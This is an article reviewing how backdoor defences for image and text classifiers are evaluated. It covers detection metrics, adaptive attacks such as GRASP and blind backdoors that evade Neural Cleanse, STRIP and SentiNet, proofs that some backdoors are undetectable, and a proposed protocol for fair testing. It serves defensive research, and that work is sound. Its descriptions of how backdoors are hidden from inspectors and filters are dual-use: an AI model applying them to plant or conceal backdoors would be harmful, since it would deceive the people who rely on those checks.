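In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Neural Cleanse had an ROC-AUC of 0.84 against ordinary backdoors in traffic-sign models. The standard cut-off flagged 60% of clean models, while a cut-off chosen to flag at most 10% of them still caught 70% of the backdoored ones. ROC-AUC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on the cut-off, and a user would need models known to be clean to find the better cut-off.

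Some researchers recommend another summary, the area under a curve that plots precision against the share of attacks detected. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that this is often more informative when the cases of interest are rare, because a large number of false alarms can still be a small percentage of all clean cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is not generally better for comparing models, and that it can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. The area also averages over thresholds, so it doesn't show what will happen at the threshold the company picks. If half the test models are backdoored, the precision will be far higher than in a marketplace where almost all models are clean.

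A user would learn more from a paper that reported:

- detection rates at a few low false-alarm rates, with thresholds fixed before testing
- what the user needs to set the threshold, such as clean inputs or reference models
- the number of clean models or inputs tested, and the confidence limits this allows
- precision for several plausible shares of backdoored models or triggered inputs
- computing time at the same settings as the error rates

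*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* likewise recommends discussing the workload that false alarms create, and computing ROC-AUC only over false-alarm rates that a user could handle. How low those rates must be depends on how rare attacks are. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) suggests that if there is one attack for every 100 normal cases, researchers should study false-alarm rates below 1%. If ten requests in 100,000 contain a trigger, the same advice means studying rates below 0.01%. Showing that a filter achieves this requires running it on about 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm, which STRIP could do in about three minutes.

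## Which side was allowed to adapt

ONION has a poor record partly because researchers chose triggers, such as sentence structures, that it could not catch. Researchers have mostly tested model inspection methods on easier attacks, with small patches for Neural Cleanse and fixed target sentences for BAIT. Comparing ONION's results on fluent triggers with the results of these methods would largely measure how hard each attacker had tried.

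The bias can favour filters too. For instance, RAP's low miss rates were measured on attacks that were not designed to evade it, whereas several teams have designed backdoors specifically to evade Neural Cleanse.

The table shows how each system did against attacks that exploit a known weakness in it. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here ran such a test.

| System | Developers' own test | Later tests |
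|---|---|---|
| ONION (filter) | – | Failed on fluent triggers |
| STRIP (filter) | Failed, though clean inputs then looked abnormal | Failed |
| RAP (filter) | – | – |
| UNMASK (filter) | Held against a direct attack, weaker on long triggers | – |
| Neural Cleanse (inspector) | Weaker on large, numerous or selective triggers | Failed |
| FeatureRE (inspector) | Judged 65% of models correctly | – |
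| PICCOLO and DBS (inspectors) | Did well on published stealthy attacks | Weaker on unusual training settings |
| BAIT (inspector) | Weaker on varied targets | – |
| CSO-LLM (inspector) | Failed on words of praise | – |
| Khilar's weight scan (inspector) | Failed | – |

A dash doesn't mean that a defence is strong. A good result in the middle column is weaker evidence than one in the last, because developers who attack their own system have little reason to keep trying once an attack fails. Abad and colleagues found that 67% of the defences published at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences, though this count doesn't show how good the attacks were. They write in their introduction that defences almost never face such attackers, but their own count contradicts this.

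In TrojAI, only the defenders could adapt. Teams revised their detectors against models the organisers had already trained, and nobody retrained those models in response. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that trigger inversion won nine of 11 rounds and weight analysis the other two. Those wins show that inversion finds backdoors whose makers did not try to hide them from it. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) likewise objects that leading detectors that judge a model by its outputs were tested against attackers who did not adapt. It studies a contest in which the attacker retrains the model and the detector recalibrates in turn.

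### Attacks designed against inspectors

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, attacked one defence from each family. Their attacker tampers with the training software, so users who trained the model themselves on clean data may see no reason to inspect it. The backdoor made an ImageNet classifier label any picture containing a small pattern as "hen". One version also learned to evade Neural Cleanse, which inspects the model. Another learned to evade SentiNet, an input filter that finds the part of an image the model relies on most and tests whether it controls the prediction on other images.

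The version that evaded Neural Cleanse lost 0.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and the one that evaded SentiNet lost 0.3, while both backdoors still worked more than 99.9% of the time. Neural Cleanse reconstructed an even larger mask for the backdoored model than for a clean one. It flags only small masks, though an unusually large one might also be a warning. Each version evaded one defence, so a user who ran both defences might still have caught either version.

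Attackers can also evade Neural Cleanse by accepting a weaker backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) did so on handwritten digits, either by changing the trigger's size or by giving up 10–30% of the attack success rate.

Zhu and colleagues studied why trigger inversion works. They found that ordinary backdoors are tolerant, meaning that distorted versions of the trigger also activate them. A gradient-based search can therefore start far from the trigger and still move towards it. Across ten attacks, Neural Cleanse generally detected the more tolerant backdoors more easily. But a backdoor can work without this tolerance. Their attack, GRASP, poisons the training data so that only close copies of the trigger activate the backdoor. The table shows the ROC-AUC of four inversion methods against an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10.

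| Method | Ordinary backdoor | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| K-arm | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Pixel | 0.92 | 0.80 |

GRASP also made repair less effective. Retraining the model against TABOR's reconstructed trigger changed the attack success rate by 97.5 percentage points for the ordinary backdoor, but by only 1.5 points for the backdoor made with GRASP.

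The paper says GRASP defeats all four methods, but this overstates the result for Pixel, which still ranked most of these models correctly. Across seven attacks and three datasets, Neural Cleanse scored 0.53 to 0.65 against GRASP, and Pixel scored 0.60 to 0.84. It is also unclear how many models these figures cover, because the paper describes two clean and two backdoored models for each dataset and network design, too few to produce a figure such as 54.7%.

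GRASP had few drawbacks for the attacker. Its triggers survived changes in brightness and image compression about as well as ordinary ones, and survived changes in contrast better. GRASP also didn't make the backdoors easier to detect by weight analysis. But an attacker who makes a trigger too fragile in order to evade inspection can become vulnerable to a simple input defence, because a user could disable the trigger by adding slight noise to every image without changing the model's normal predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary patch triggers tolerate far more noise than the model's normal predictions do, so in practice an attacker can make a trigger much more fragile before this defence works.

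An attacker may be able to evade detection without a special method, by changing only how intensively a model learns its backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested this on text classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, using three detectors. In one TrojAI round, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and a classifier trained on weight statistics had each caught 69%. The tests covered two datasets and three triggers, making 18 combinations with the three detectors. Training the backdoor much more intensively than usual made it harder to detect in 12 of the 18, and so did training it less intensively. On a hate-speech dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

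Gentle training evades detection by leaving the backdoor weak, so a search may reach the real trigger without identifying it. Intensive training removes the gradients around the trigger, much as GRASP does, and moves the weights far from those of the models used to train the weight classifier. Gentle training worked better against PICCOLO and intensive training against the other two detectors, so attackers would benefit from knowing which detector they faced. PICCOLO detected almost none of the normally trained backdoors on film reviews, so its detection rate there could hardly fall further.

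One of the three triggers was the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*. Yan and colleagues found rare words easier to detect than the other triggers, so inspectors also tend to do worse on the fluent triggers that defeat ONION.

Inspectors can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed most of the backdoored models even though the trigger was deliberately small and simple. Abad and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, BAN and a third inspector detected successful patch backdoors but missed successful ones planted by Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct. But a trigger that people can't see may be easy for an inspector to find. Of the attacks in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Neural Cleanse caught those that worked on every class and missed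 those that worked on only one.

### One attacker against both families

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) tuned one attack to evade both Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Both detectors were fairly effective against the standard version of the attack, but the paper concludes that the tuned version can evade several detectors at once. STRIP did very well against a similar attack in the later TrojanZoo study, possibly because that attack was not tuned to evade STRIP.

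Riaz and Yu's unreliable backdoors (2026) also weakened both Neural Cleanse and STRIP, though the attacks clearly succeeded less often. Other recent tests each cover one family of defence. *TED-LaST* (2025) revises an earlier detector of triggered inputs to withstand three evasion strategies, which it calls laundry, slow release and target mapping. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority checks a model provider by posing as a customer. The paper tests its inspector against a provider who knows the exact method, and notes that a provider who suspects a check can deliver a clean model.

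An inspection method can look robust because the attack it was tested against was aimed at something else. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison withstood an attack designed to fool only a comparison of outputs, whereas Khilar's weight scan failed when attacked directly.

### What the proofs rule out

Some backdoors are provably impossible to find in any reasonable time, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to build a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The paper's theorems differ in which models they cover and what the defender can see.

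| Models covered | What the defender has | What no efficient method can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The ability to query the original and backdoored models | Find an input on which they differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | The full model and its training data | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one | Certain lattice problems are hard |
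| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | The full model and its training data | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network is hard |

The construction behind the first row adds a signature check to the model. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoor activates when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone who reads the weights cannot efficiently find such an input, which rules out trigger inversion. Weight analysis might still succeed, because they did not try to hide the check. A defender who found the check could run it on every input and refuse any that passed.

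The backdoors in the other two rows also defeat weight analysis, but only in networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting values while training sets the output layer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Ordinary training changes every layer by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive it. Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than what they prove.

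Another defence, which doesn't depend on detection, averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. It works if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan a larger trigger, so this defence is vulnerable to adaptive attackers too.

A defender who sees the triggered input has a better chance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

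1. The attacker chooses a kind of input and a normal function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input, *x\**, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x\** but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with *x\**, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the two cases look alike. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

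$$1-c\cdot d\cdot\varepsilon$$

where *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. (Guessing always gives at least one half.) The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the model's answers, and checks whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the test reliable. A backdoor that changes very few answers will usually be absent from the samples, so the relearned functions give the original answer.

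When computing time is limited, the defence still works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. But for general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. This theorem covers functions that the attacker writes directly, and does not show that ordinary training produces such functions.

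*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose 10,000 labelled examples teach a model when to activate its backdoor. A defender with as many such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. So if the rule for what counts as a trigger is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a backdoor that depends on it.

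Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as input. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on labelled examples reached 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. With the sentence-structure trigger from *Hidden Killer*, the backdoored models averaged 86% and the defenders 84%.

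A defender can therefore learn fluent triggers, but only if they already have many labelled examples. Kaneko also tried to produce the examples with PICCOLO, which worked reasonably well for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to appear, but mostly failed for ten. Kaneko describes this defender as starting with access only to the model, but the search also used the backdoor's target text, which a real buyer would not know. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or design the poisoned inputs around a secret.

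None of these proofs shows that an inspector must fail, or that one can always succeed, in the usual case, where a buyer has a large network trained by gradient descent and no examples of the trigger. The buyer therefore has to rely on experiments.

### A fair test

An adaptive attack is hard to interpret unless researchers also report what the attacker gave up. The table lists the sacrifices they have reported.

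| Defence | Reported cost of evading it |
|---|---|
| ONION, with a sentence-structure trigger | Attack success of 98% on film reviews, instead of 100% with a rare word |
| STRIP | 0.7 points of clean accuracy, and abnormal scores on clean images |
| SentiNet | 0.3 points of clean accuracy |
| Neural Cleanse, ImageNet | 0.9 points of clean accuracy |
| Neural Cleanse, handwritten digits | 10–30% of attack success, or a different trigger size |
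| Khilar's weight scan | No measured loss |
| UNMASK, direct attack | Attack success down from 82% to 6% |

UNMASK looks strongest here, but only its developers have attacked it, and a three-word trigger was often an easier way to get past it. A defence should be judged by the easiest attack that works, and finding that attack takes people who want the defence to fail.

A fair comparison of the two families could work as follows:

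1. An independent team trains a shared set of clean and backdoored models, using several training methods and both simple and fluent triggers.
2. The developers of each filter and inspector fix their thresholds on separate clean data, with the same allowance for tuning. Both families aim for the same share of clean requests lost, including those lost when an inspector rejects a clean model.
3. Attackers receive the code of every defence and the same computing budget for each. They attack each defence separately, and then attack a filter and an inspector together.
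4. An attack counts only if the backdoor still works and clean accuracy stays above a limit set in advance. Backdoors that succeed only occasionally get their own category, because some attackers can choose which inputs to submit.
5. The defenders may revise their systems once, and the attackers may respond. The final scores come from new models that neither side has seen.
6. The results give detection rates before and after adaptation, along with the attackers' losses in accuracy and attack success, their computing time and the access they needed.

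Step 3 gives attackers the same budget against filters and inspectors. An attacker can often evade a filter by choosing another trigger, but evading an inspector usually requires training another model, so the same budget allows fewer attempts. The test should count this difference because it is a real advantage of inspection.

Such a test would take a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of it for 2,798 runs, and several defences did not finish within ten hours. They propose a public list of baseline results so that new papers don't have to repeat old experiments. Publishing the adaptive models as well would let developers of later inspectors start with attacks that had already evaded earlier ones, though each new inspector would still need an attack designed against it.
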